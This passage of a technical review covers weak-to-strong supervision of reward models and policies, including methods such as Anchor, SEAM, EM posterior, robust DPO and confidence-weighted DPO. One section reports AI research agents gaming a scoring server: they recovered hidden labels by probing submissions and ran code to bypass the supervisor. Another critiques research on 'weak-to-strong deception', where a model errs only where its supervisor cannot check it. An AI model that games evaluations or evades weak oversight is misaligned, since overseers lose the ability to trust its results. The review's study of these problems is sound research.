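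Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representations toward features of one dataset. Their remedy, called Anchor, penalizes that movement. At each layer, a language model represents every token of an answer as a vector, known as a hidden state. Anchor keeps a frozen copy of the strong model as it was before training on weak labels, runs each answer through both versions and measures the distance between their hidden states:

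D(x, y) = average over the tokens of y of ‖h − h₀‖² / d

Here h is the student's hidden state at the last layer, h₀ is the frozen copy's, and d is the number of dimensions. The loss for a pair is then

loss = soft-label loss + λ · [D(x, A) + D(x, B)]

The student can still change its representations, but only where the change improves its fit to the weak labels by more than it increases the penalty. Training takes about 14% longer, and the frozen copy is not needed afterwards.

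The lightest penalty tested worked best. For the Llama student on HelpSteer3, the raw gain was 2.58 points with λ = 0.01, 2.69 with 0.001 and 3.57 with 0.0001, compared with 1.71 for plain training (λ = 0). The researchers used 0.0001 for all other experiments. They didn't test smaller nonzero values, which might work better.

Anchor was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with plain training, the confidence loss and SEAM. That count overstates Anchor's advantage because it includes both 24 out-of-distribution gains and 24 net transfer scores. These two measures differ only when a student loses accuracy on its own dataset, and no Anchor student did. On accuracy alone, with ties counted as fractions, Anchor did best in 9.5 of 12 tests on the students' own datasets and 11 of 24 tests on other datasets. If the four methods were equally good, each would win about 6 of those 24.

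The improvement is clearer on average. Anchor cut the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and the part due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. With Anchor, the reward model also picked the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts 2.2 points more often than with plain training.

Other ways of limiting training helped less consistently than Anchor. In the Llama experiment on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 3.80 points, and a penalty on changes to the model's weights raised it to 4.16, compared with 8.19 for Anchor. On UltraFeedback, the weight penalty did better than Anchor, with a gain of 9.03 points against 7.93. Preserving what the model had already learned seems to help, but the case for doing it through hidden states is weaker.

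To test the proposed mechanism, Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama models and fitted a linear probe to their hidden states using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The probe reached 75.2% on HelpSteer3 after Anchor training and 71.1% after plain training, which shows that preferences are easier to read from the Anchor model. Because the paper's comparison doesn't include a probe of the model before training, it can't show whether plain training made preferences harder to read.

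Anchor failed clearly in one case, a Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The weak supervisor scored 59.43%, the plain student 59.39% and the Anchor student 56.82%. The strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels reached only 58.40%, also below the smaller weak supervisor, so weak labels can't be the main problem. The large Qwen3 model may learn something from HelpSteer3 that is wrong for the short answers in Anthropic Helpful. Changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix the failure.

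A different remedy is to use several weak supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes RAVEN, a method in which the strong model learns how much weight to give each supervisor. By the end of training, the model usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was best on the new data, without seeing correct labels for that data. This is useful because supervisors that do similarly well on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. RAVEN wouldn't help if all the supervisors made the same mistake.

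### Reasoning from the strong model, labels from the weak one

Unlike Anchor, SEAM tries to improve the weak labels before the student trains on them. For each pair of answers, the strong model picks the principle that seems most relevant from a list of 11, such as being informative, objective or law-abiding, and writes an argument comparing the two answers. SEAM then measures the strong model's resulting confidence as the fall in entropy from an even choice. A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 choice about 0.47 bits, so an argument that moves the strong model from 50–50 to 90–10 scores about 0.53.

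The strong model keeps adding principles while the score rises. If the score falls, it backs up and tries another principle. It stops after a second fall at the same point. The weak model reads the last argument that raised the score and chooses between the answers. SEAM then discards the half of the pairs with the lowest average scores.

Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the supervisor and the base model Qwen2-7B as the student. Averaged over six datasets, the supervisor's labels were 54.6% correct alone, 60.7% correct with the strong model's arguments, and 66.3% correct among the half that SEAM kept. The students' average accuracy rose from 56.0% with plain labels to 60.1%, against a ceiling of 67.8%. Li and colleagues also used the reward models to label pairs for DPO. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to its starting model on 73.5% of prompts with SEAM, 72.7%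 with the ceiling reward model and 32.8% with plain weak labels.

These supervisors had not trained on the datasets they labeled. Le and colleagues' supervisors had, which is probably why SEAM did so badly on the students' own datasets in that study. A supervisor that has already learned one dataset's standards may become less accurate when it has to follow a general argument instead.

The hardest dataset for Li and colleagues was Anthropic Harmless, where only 42.6% of the supervisor's labels were correct. This is worse than chance, so the supervisor must have systematically favored the answers that people rejected, perhaps because the more harmful answer was often the more helpful one. On the test set, the plain student scored 38.7%, below the supervisor's 44.5%. This would be expected if the student filtered out the supervisor's random errors and repeated its systematic mistake more consistently.

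Methods that use the strong model's confidence to override or filter the labels barely helped on this dataset, with students at about 41%. Li and colleagues argue that they helped so little because the strong model does not understand human values about harmlessness. A reviewer objected that the student might be copying the supervisor's errors. In reply, Li and colleagues replaced the strong base model with its instruction-tuned version, and harmful corrections fell by an average of 1.6%. So the strong model's values seem to explain some of the failure but probably not most of it.

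The same reviewer pointed out that SEAM assumes the strong model is honestly trying to apply the principles. The weak model makes the final choice, but it first reads an argument the strong model wrote, and SEAM's experiments did not include a strong model that was trying to mislead the weak model.

### Correcting labels with the student's own judgments

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents searched for better ways to use weak labels. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was the base model Qwen3-4B-Base. Both learned from chat comparisons in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

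Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% at best. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy started from a different broad suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method reached 97%. A run without separate starting suggestions reached almost three times the human result.

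The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had PGRs between 62% and 93%. One of them, called EM posterior, reached 78% and shows how a student's own judgments can correct its supervisor's labels. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard way of estimating hidden quantities, which here are the correct labels. The method has six steps:

1. Ask the strong base model which answer is better, before any training. Do this with several prompt wordings and with the answers in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first answer cancels out. The average result gives a prior probability that A is better.
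2. Record how confident the weak supervisor was, how far the strong model leaned toward one answer, how stable that lean was across wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Estimate the supervisor's error rates from these features. The correct labels are unknown, so the method chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, given the strong model's priors.
4. Combine the prior with the weak label using Bayes' rule, which gives a corrected probability that A is better. An adjustment then sharpens or softens that probability.
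5. Train the student on the corrected probabilities.
6. Use the trained student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, recompute the labels and retrain. The method does this twice.

The PIN question from the first section shows what the fourth step does. Answer A is right, but the weak judge chose B. Suppose the method estimates that, on pairs like this one, the judge picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. If the strong model's prior for A is 80%, the corrected probability is

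P(A is better | judge chose B) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67

The label switches from B to A, though with less confidence than the strong model had alone. With a prior of 60%, the corrected probability would be 43%, and the label would still favor B. If the judge picked B equally often in both cases, its choice would carry no information and the corrected probability would equal the prior.

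The correction can also make a correct label wrong. If the judge correctly chose A but the strong model's prior for A was only 20%, the same error rates would give A a corrected probability of 30%, and the student would learn the wrong answer. The method has trouble with mistakes that both models share, because their agreement looks like evidence that the label is right. It works best when the strong model already knows more about the question than the judge does and the two make different mistakes.

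### How much of the 97% is real

The 97% is the best result of a long search in which the agents could submit unlimited predictions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. If 100 equally good submissions varied with a standard deviation of 5 points of PGR, the highest would be about 12 points above their true average.

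Some agents worked out correct labels from the scores by changing the prediction for only one pair and checking whether PGR rose. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to see if it was correct, which made the supervisor unnecessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified shortcuts such as running the code. Disqualifying shortcuts doesn't remove the bias from choosing the highest of many legitimate scores.

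Tests on other tasks give some evidence that the best method's score was not just luck. With its settings retuned but its design unchanged, the method reached a PGR of 94% on judging mathematics answers and 47% on judging code. The second method the researchers tried reached 75% on mathematics but did worse than the weak supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

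The researchers also tried EM posterior on a chat preference dataset, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of only 78%. So the most effective method, with a PGR of 97%, remains untested at that scale.

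Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step. The base model barely favored either answer on the production comparisons, so its judgments could correct little. In the PIN example, a prior of 52% for A would give a corrected probability of 35%, almost the same as the 33% with no prior preference, and the label would stay B. The researchers asked the base model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would get more out of it. If that also failed, the result would fit the 2023 suggestion that base models don't clearly represent which reply people prefer.

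Methods found by agents sometimes work on larger models. In a later project on ten other alignment problems, Anthropic found that such methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. For weak labels, a more informative test would be to run the 97% method once, without further changes, on new comparisons. Wen and colleagues have released the code and data needed for this test.

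### Why the results differ from those of 2023

| Study | Student | Gap between supervisor and ceiling | PGR without the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | GPT-4-family base models | At most about 12 points | About 10% |
| Le and colleagues, Llama | Instruction-tuned, 8B | 1.9 to 5.3 points | 84%, pooled |
| Le and colleagues, Qwen3 | Instruction-tuned, 8B | 0.1 to 3.5 points | −16%, pooled |
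| Li and colleagues, helpfulness | Base, 7B | 8.5 and 12.7 points | 64% and 98% |
| Li and colleagues, harmlessness | Base, 7B | 19.6 and 38.3 points | −30% and −3% |
| Wen and colleagues | Base, 4B | Substantial | 23%, best of four tuned methods |

Instruction tuning may explain some of the differences between these results, but it can't explain all of them. An instruction-tuned student has already learned a good deal about which answers people like, so it has less to learn from weak labels. That fits the high Llama results and the low result that Wen and colleagues got by hand with a base model. But the Qwen3 students were also instruction-tuned and did badly, while Li and colleagues' base students recovered most of the gap on helpfulness.

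The size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling also matters, and it depends on what the supervisor has learned. Le and colleagues trained their supervisors on correct labels from the same dataset, and the ceilings were often only two or three points higher, so a student could match them with a very small improvement. Li and colleagues' supervisors had no such training, so part of their gap on helpfulness may reflect inexperience with the task, which a larger model could easily overcome. On harmlessness, the gap was large because the supervisor often preferred the wrong answer, and the student learned to do the same.

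Model family made a large difference even with the same data and training settings. On HelpSteer3, the plain Llama student gained 1.71 points, while the plain Qwen3 student lost 3.06. With early stopping, the Qwen3 student lost even more, 3.84 points. The 2023 experiments used a single family of models, so their low PGR may be partly specific to that family.

The later studies also used different test data. Labelers' shared habits may matter less in public datasets than in the ChatGPT comparisons, and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels may be easier for a language model to predict than people's choices. None of these studies isolated the effect of the change in data.

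A high PGR can also come from the student's own knowledge, with little help from the supervisor. Li and colleagues tested this by having the strong base model label the pairs itself. Students trained on those labels averaged 58.3%, compared with 56.0% for students trained on the weak supervisor's labels. On HelpSteer they scored 78.1%, above the 75.3% ceiling, without any contribution from the weak supervisor. For questions of fact, relying on the student this way may make the best use of its knowledge. For questions about what people want, it gives the student's existing preferences more influence and the supervisor's less, even when the supervisor is right.

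## Training larger policies on preference labels from smaller judges

Unlike a student reward model, which only ranks existing answers, a policy trained on weak labels writes its own, so researchers can compare them directly with the answers of a policy trained on human labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, made this comparison and concluded that labels from a 125-million-parameter model can match or even beat human labels, though their results are better evidence that the weak labels match human labels than that they beat them.

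### A judge with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li mainly used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. After filtering by length, they had about 100,000 training pairs. They kept the human labels on one part of the data and hid them on the rest. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, OPT-125M, on the preferred replies in the labeled part, then train it on the labeled pairs with DPO.
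2. Compute the small model's implicit reward for both replies in each remaining pair. The reply with the higher reward becomes the preferred one, however small its lead.
3. Fine-tune a larger model on the replies that the small model preferred, then train it with DPO on the small model's labels.

The baseline was the same larger model trained on the same pairs with the original human labels. The policies were all models that are now old, namely OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

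A separate reward model, fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, scored the policies' replies to test prompts. This is often called a gold reward model because it stands in for the true reward. The OPT-1.3B policy averaged 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels, up from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning. The Mistral-7B policy averaged 7.90 with weak labels and 7.19 with human labels. Labels from two other small judges gave similar results. On summaries of Reddit posts, policies of every size also scored higher with weak labels than with human labels.

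The lead for OPT-1.3B is too small to show that weak labels are better. Over five more random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23. The lead for Mistral-7B is larger, at 0.71, but Tao and Li repeated only the OPT-1.3B experiment. They also had GPT-4 compare the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts for each of five models, and the win rates were all close to 50%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so this test could miss a modest difference in either direction.

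The judge's size mattered little. OPT-1.3B did about as well with labels from OPT-125M as with labels from another OPT-1.3B or from Llama-3-8B. GPT-4's labels sometimes gave worse results, but GPT-4 worked only from a prompt, while the other judges had been trained on human comparisons from the same dataset.

### Why so many disagreements cost so little

The OPT-125M judge agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. To find out why the policy did so well anyway, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on several subsets of the labels, and on human labels they had flipped at random.

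| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Agreement with people | Average lead of the preferred reply | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| Weak | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Weak, only pairs where people agree | 100% | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| Weak, only pairs where people disagree | 0% | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| Human, with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | about 0.3 | 3.91 |
| Only the flipped pairs | 0% | about −1.5 | 1.53 |

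The leads and the policy scores both come from the gold reward model. The leads in the last two rows are calculated from the human average of 1.52, because random flipping affects clear and close pairs alike.

The weak judge's errors fall mostly on pairs where the two replies are about equally good. When the judge and people disagree, the gold reward model scores the human choice only 0.36 higher on average. Replacing human labels with weak ones therefore keeps 81% of the average lead, while randomly flipping human labels at the same rate would keep only 21%. GPT-4 also had trouble with these pairs. When Tao and Li asked it about the same pair ten times, it gave its more frequent answer 66% of the time where the judge and people disagreed, close to the 62% expected from coin tosses, and 84% of the time where they agreed.

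In the 2023 experiment on science questions, student models filtered out random errors but kept a supervisor's systematic ones. With preference labels, random errors do more harm than systematic ones. A science question has one right answer, so every wrong label is fully wrong, but a wrong preference label does very little harm if the two replies are almost equally good.

The table also suggests that this experiment can't distinguish a fair judge from an excellent one. Once the average lead exceeds about 1.2, the policy's score hardly changes, even when the lead almost doubles. That would explain why larger judges brought no benefit. The judge's ability might matter much more on tasks where the better answer is hard to recognize, such as checking a long proof.

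Tao and Li also point out that the policy improved by 1.79 over the untrained model even when every label contradicted the human choice. But they first fine-tuned that policy on the replies in its training pairs, which could teach a base model to hold a conversation regardless of the labels. Without a score for fine-tuning alone, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the preference labels.

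### Whether the evaluator shares the judge's tastes

If the gold reward model and the weak judge share a bias toward superficial features, the comparison favors weak labels. Tao and Li's data allow a partial check. On the pairs where the judge and people disagreed, the gold reward model scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 46% of the time. Tao and Li take this as evidence that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment. That may be true of individual pairs, but overall the gold reward model still favored the human labels slightly more often.

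This doesn't rule out shared preferences between the weak judge and the gold reward model, because a policy can exaggerate a feature that makes little difference in the original pairs. In one HH-RLHF prompt, the user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human labeler preferred a reply that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. The weak judge preferred a list of vegetables, and the gold reward model also scored the list higher, 6.82 to 3.25. If both models consistently favor direct answers over clarifying questions, a policy trained on the weak labels will stop asking such questions and receive higher gold scores. People may also prefer this, but the gold scores can't show whether they do.

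Tao and Li repeated the evaluation with two other reward models and again found that weak labels did better than human ones. This strengthens the result only if the evaluators have different biases, and reward models trained on similar public comparisons may not. The GPT-4 test is also biased, because its prompt asked for ratings of "level of detail" as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. Blind ratings by new human raters, with the two policies' replies matched for length, would better test whether weak labels can beat human ones.

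### Correcting for random errors

If labels are wrong at a known rate, a change to the loss can cancel the errors on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε, which must be below one half. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair as labeled, and L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. The robust DPO loss is

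robust loss = [(1 − ε) L − ε L′] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let C be the loss under the correct label and W the loss under the wrong one. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

{(1 − ε) [(1 − ε) C − ε W] + ε [(1 − ε) W − ε C]} / (1 − 2ε)

The terms with W cancel, leaving C multiplied by [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals C. On average, then, the policy trains as if every label were correct.

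In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient rises from 0 to 1 as the policy disagrees more strongly with the label. Robust DPO adds the constant ε / (1 − 2ε) to every pair's weight, which is 0.75 when ε = 0.3. Suppose the policy already strongly favors the right answer on a large group of similar pairs, and 30% of their labels are wrong. In ordinary DPO, the correct labels have almost no weight, so the wrong ones push the policy away from the right answer with an average weight of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. In robust DPO, the correct labels contribute 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 and the wrong ones 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525 in the opposite direction, so they cancel.

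The correction doesn't restore the lost information. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of wrong labels, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. With 39.4% of labels wrong, the first factor is 4.7, so matching the bound for clean labels would take about 22 times as many pairs.

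Robust DPO can't remove errors that follow a pattern. If a judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 30% of pairs, its overall error rate is 30%. But every label in those pairs is wrong, so no correct labels offset them, and the added constant gives the wrong labels even more influence on training. Robust DPO also needs a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning by cross-validation. If the validation labels come from the same weak judge, tuning won't reveal the judge's consistent errors.

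### Weighting pairs by the judge's confidence

A weak judge's error rate differs from pair to pair, and its own scores give some indication of where it is high. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use those scores to decide how much each label counts. Their judge is an ordinary reward model that gives each answer a score s. If p is the probability that the judge assigns to its preferred answer, the confidence is

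confidence = 2 × [σ(s preferred − s rejected) − 0.5] = 2p − 1

Confidence-weighted DPO keeps all the pairs and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that is 0 when the two responses' scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows.

In the PIN question from the first section, the weak judge wrongly scored the long answer B 0.4 above the short answer A, so p is 0.60 and the confidence is 0.20. Suppose a second pair asks for the capital of Australia. One answer says "Canberra", and the other argues at length for Sydney. The judge scores the short answer higher by 3, so p is 0.95 and the confidence is 0.91. At the start of DPO, each pair's gradient is scaled by 0.5, and their effects on length cancel because one label favors a long answer and the other a short one. Weighting by confidence changes the factor to 0.45 for the Canberra pair and 0.10 for the PIN pair, so the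 policy moves toward the short answer.

Weighting labels by confidence works only if confident labels are more often correct. If the judge had been confident about the PIN question and unsure about Canberra, the same weighting would have pushed the policy the wrong way. Unlike a soft label, a weighted hard label sets no target for how strongly the policy should favor the chosen response, so it keeps pushing in the same direction, only more gently.

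Afzali and colleagues trained each judge on 30% of the human labels, used it to label the other 70% of pairs, and trained the policy on those labels. They measured success by how often a gold reward model scored the policy's reply above that of a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average success rates over HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback.

| Judge and policy | Loss | Human labels | Weak labels | Weighted weak labels |
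|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, OPT-13B | DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT-125M, OPT-13B | Robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | Robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Afzali and colleagues followed Tao and Li's procedure in the unweighted condition, so it is also a partial replication. Averaged over these four rows and two more with another variant of DPO, the results were 65.7% with weak labels and 65.8% with human labels. This supports Tao and Li's finding that weak labels can match human labels, but not that they can outperform them.

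The replication also makes the match harder to interpret. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M as the judge using Tao and Li's method, it agreed with people on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 60.6% in the original study. Their own judge reached 63.8%. If labels that agree with people barely more often than chance produce policies as good as human labels do, then either human labels add little in this setup or the evaluation can't detect what they add.

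Weighting raised the average to 69.1%, about 3.3 points higher than with human labels. But part of the gain over unweighted labels may come from the more accurate judge, so the effect of weighting is better measured by using the same judge's labels with and without weights. On HH-RLHF, adding weights raised OPT-1.3B's score from 65.9% to 69.9% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 63.2% to 75.2%.

Robust DPO alone didn't improve results with weak labels, as expected if the errors in those labels follow a pattern. But Afzali and colleagues set ε, the assumed rate of flipped labels, to 0.1, and their judges disagreed with people on at least 30% of pairs, so this wasn't a fair test of the method.

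### Fewer human labels

Afzali and colleagues also report that, in a single run, weighted training with 20% of the human labels beat ordinary DPO with all of them, 70.3% to 69.7%. Scores in their main experiments typically varied by one to five points between three parts of the test set, so the 0.6-point difference shows at most that the two methods did about equally well.

With 30% of the labels, weighted training beat full human labeling in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The exception was OPT-1.3B on the full HH-RLHF dataset, where weighted training lost by 2 points. These margins depend heavily on the baseline. For OPT-1.3B trained on HH-RLHF with human labels, the paper reports 71.5% in one comparison and 64.4% in another. The weighted policy scored 69.9%, between the two.

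GPT-4 also preferred the weighted policies on average, which makes it less likely that the gain is a quirk of one reward model. But a small judge is most confident about differences that are easy to see, and weighting concentrates training on them. If an automated evaluator also rewards those differences, a policy could score higher without improving in ways that are harder to notice.

Some confident labels are bad. In one pair about avoiding taxes, the judge was 99.99% confident in a reply that told the user to download something from a browser. Afzali and colleagues also tested deliberate sabotage by adding harmful examples, marked as preferred, to the judge's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted policy's success rate on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, while the unweighted policy's fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. Weighting limited the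 damage but didn't prevent the policy from picking up the judge's bias.

### Labeling the policy's own answers

All of these experiments used pairs collected before training. In an online version, the policy writes two new answers to each prompt, a judge picks one, and the policy trains on that choice before writing more. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They did so because asking people for fresh labels throughout training would cost too much, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Online labeling keeps the comparisons relevant to the policy's current answers, but the judge has to assess answers unlike those it learned from.

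Afzali and colleagues tried this with their Qwen2.5-0.5B judge and a 3-billion-parameter policy. On HH-RLHF, the weighted policy's success rate was 55.1% online and 61.3% with fixed pairs. On Reddit summaries, it fell from 56.6% to 46.2%, so the policy lost to its starting point more often than it won. With a public reward model as the online judge, ordinary DPO reached 85.3% and 66.9%.

The judge's size can't explain this difference, since the public reward model also has half a billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the policy's new answers and the fixed pairs they used to train their judge. Confidence weighting doesn't help here because a judge can be confident and wrong about unfamiliar answers. A small judge's training data may therefore matter more than its size in online training, but confirming this would require testing judges of several sizes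 trained on the same data.

### Conflicting goals and "deception"

Average quality can hide a change in which inputs a policy handles badly. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worry that a strong model may behave well where its weak supervisor can check it but badly elsewhere, which they call weak-to-strong deception. They trained models to prefer harmless answers while also giving them a conflicting goal.

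The supervisors and students ranged from GPT-2 models to Mistral-7B, with further tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each supervisor trained on 4,000 correctly labeled harmlessness pairs and then labeled 4,000 more for the student. The student trained on these with DPO or with SimPO, a related method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The conflict took two forms:

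- In the explicit version, whenever the student ranked a training pair wrongly, an extra loss rewarded it for the mistake.
- In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 human-labeled pairs about helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues measure deception on the test pairs that the student ranks correctly without the conflict and wrongly with it. A model counts as "knowing" a pair if it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 75%. The deception score is the share of these pairs that a strong model trained on correct labels knows and the supervisor doesn't.

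Yang and colleagues found such pairs in every preference setting they tested, and the score generally rose with the gap in ability between supervisor and student. Part of this rise is automatic, because a more capable student has more knowledge that the supervisor lacks. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, however, the score grew faster than the share of such pairs in the whole test set. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

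That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which shows where errors occur but not why. Deception normally means trying to give another party a false belief. These students ranked fixed pairs of answers without communicating with their supervisors, and the experiment did not test whether they represented what a supervisor knew. A student that became less reliable wherever its training had been poor would get the same score.

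Yang and colleagues' own example fits that simpler explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the student must prefer a reply about legal ways to get affordable energy. The supervisor gives this safe reply a probability of 43%, and the strong model trained on correct labels gives it 99%. The student trained on weak labels gives it only 53%, even without the conflict, and adding helpfulness data lowers this to 30%. This is a drop of about 0.97 in log-odds, which would take a pair from 75% to 53% and leave it correctly ranked. An equal drop across all pairs would therefore cause errors mainly where the student was already unsure, and weak supervision is likely to leave it unsure where the supervisor knows little. The explicit conflict strengthens this effect because its extra loss applies only to pairs that the student already ranks wrongly.

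Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity when they compare weak labels with correct labels and no conflict. They argue that adding a conflict resolves it because the student trained without the conflict serves as a reference. But that reference shows only whether the student got a pair right, not how close its answer was to changing. One control would be to train the student on an equal number of unrelated preference pairs and record where its new errors fall. If they fell in the same places, the pattern would have nothing to do with helpfulness or with deceiving a supervisor.

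Yang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the supervisor was correct and at least 75% confident, but the deception scores barely fell. In a reward-model experiment, they also weighted each pair by 2p − 1, as Afzali and colleagues later did, again with little benefit. Both remedies reduce training on pairs that are difficult for the supervisor, so the student may remain unsure about them. Adding an intermediate model between the supervisor and student lowered the scores somewhat.

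"Errors the supervisor would miss" describes the result better than "deception". Such errors are a practical problem whatever their cause, because a developer who relied on the weak supervisor to check the student in these experiments would overlook some of the damage done by the second goal. With SimPO, many students also ranked pairs less accurately than their supervisors even without a conflict, especially when the supervisor was one of the two smallest GPT-2 models. So the match between weak and human labels in Tao and Li's experiments doesn't hold for every method and measure.

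## Preference pairs built from the answers of weak models

In the experiments so far, a weak model judged answers that it had not necessarily written. Another kind of weak supervision uses answers written by two small models, one larger than the other. Both models answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as the preferred one, without a judge comparing the two. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained models on such pairs and found that a student could improve even if it was already better than both models that wrote the answers.

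"Delta" means the difference in quality between the two answers. The hypothesis is that the student can learn from some natural pairs to do better than the preferred answer, even though that answer is no better than what the student can already write, so fine-tuning on it doesn't help. This doesn't imply that pairs built from the answers of any two weak models will work.

### Why comparison can help where imitation hurts

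Suppose a student's answers score 8 out of 10, and two weak answers to the same prompt score 5 and 3. Supervised fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write answers like the better one. If a training step moves the student's score a tenth of the way towards 5, the score falls to 8 + 0.1 × (5 − 8) = 7.7. Preference training instead follows the difference between the two weak answers, which is +2 regardless of the student's score. A step that adds a tenth of this difference raises the score to 8 + 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 8.2.

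Real answers differ in many ways at once, which gives preference training an advantage over fine-tuning on the better answer. Fine-tuning makes everything in that answer more likely, including its mistakes. Preference training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the effects largely cancel for anything the two have in common. For example, if both weak answers get the same date wrong but only the better one checks its arithmetic, the pair teaches the student to check arithmetic and does little to teach it the wrong date.

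The difference can also be misleading. Suppose the two weak answers differ only in length, and both are too short. The one that scores 5 has 200 words, and the one that scores 3 has 100. The student already writes 300 words, which is about right, so training on this pair makes its answers too long, and its score falls below 8. Similarly, if the larger model uses more bullet points, the student may learn to use them too, even though they didn't cause the difference in quality.

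### Controlled experiments

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. When the labels were reversed, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed. The direction of the preference therefore caused the increase, but the trained model turned almost every word into a heading because the pairs didn't indicate where to stop.

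In a test of general quality, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, but the 1.1-point difference between the two directions of preference is less likely to be.

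The harm from imitation was much larger than this when Geng and colleagues trained the same model on a public preference dataset after removing all answers by comparably strong models. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers cut the model's average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

### A full post-training comparison

Tülu 3 is an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. For its preference data, strong models answered about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the answers with pairs of answers from small models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

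| Preference pairs | Model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various strong models | 63.0 |

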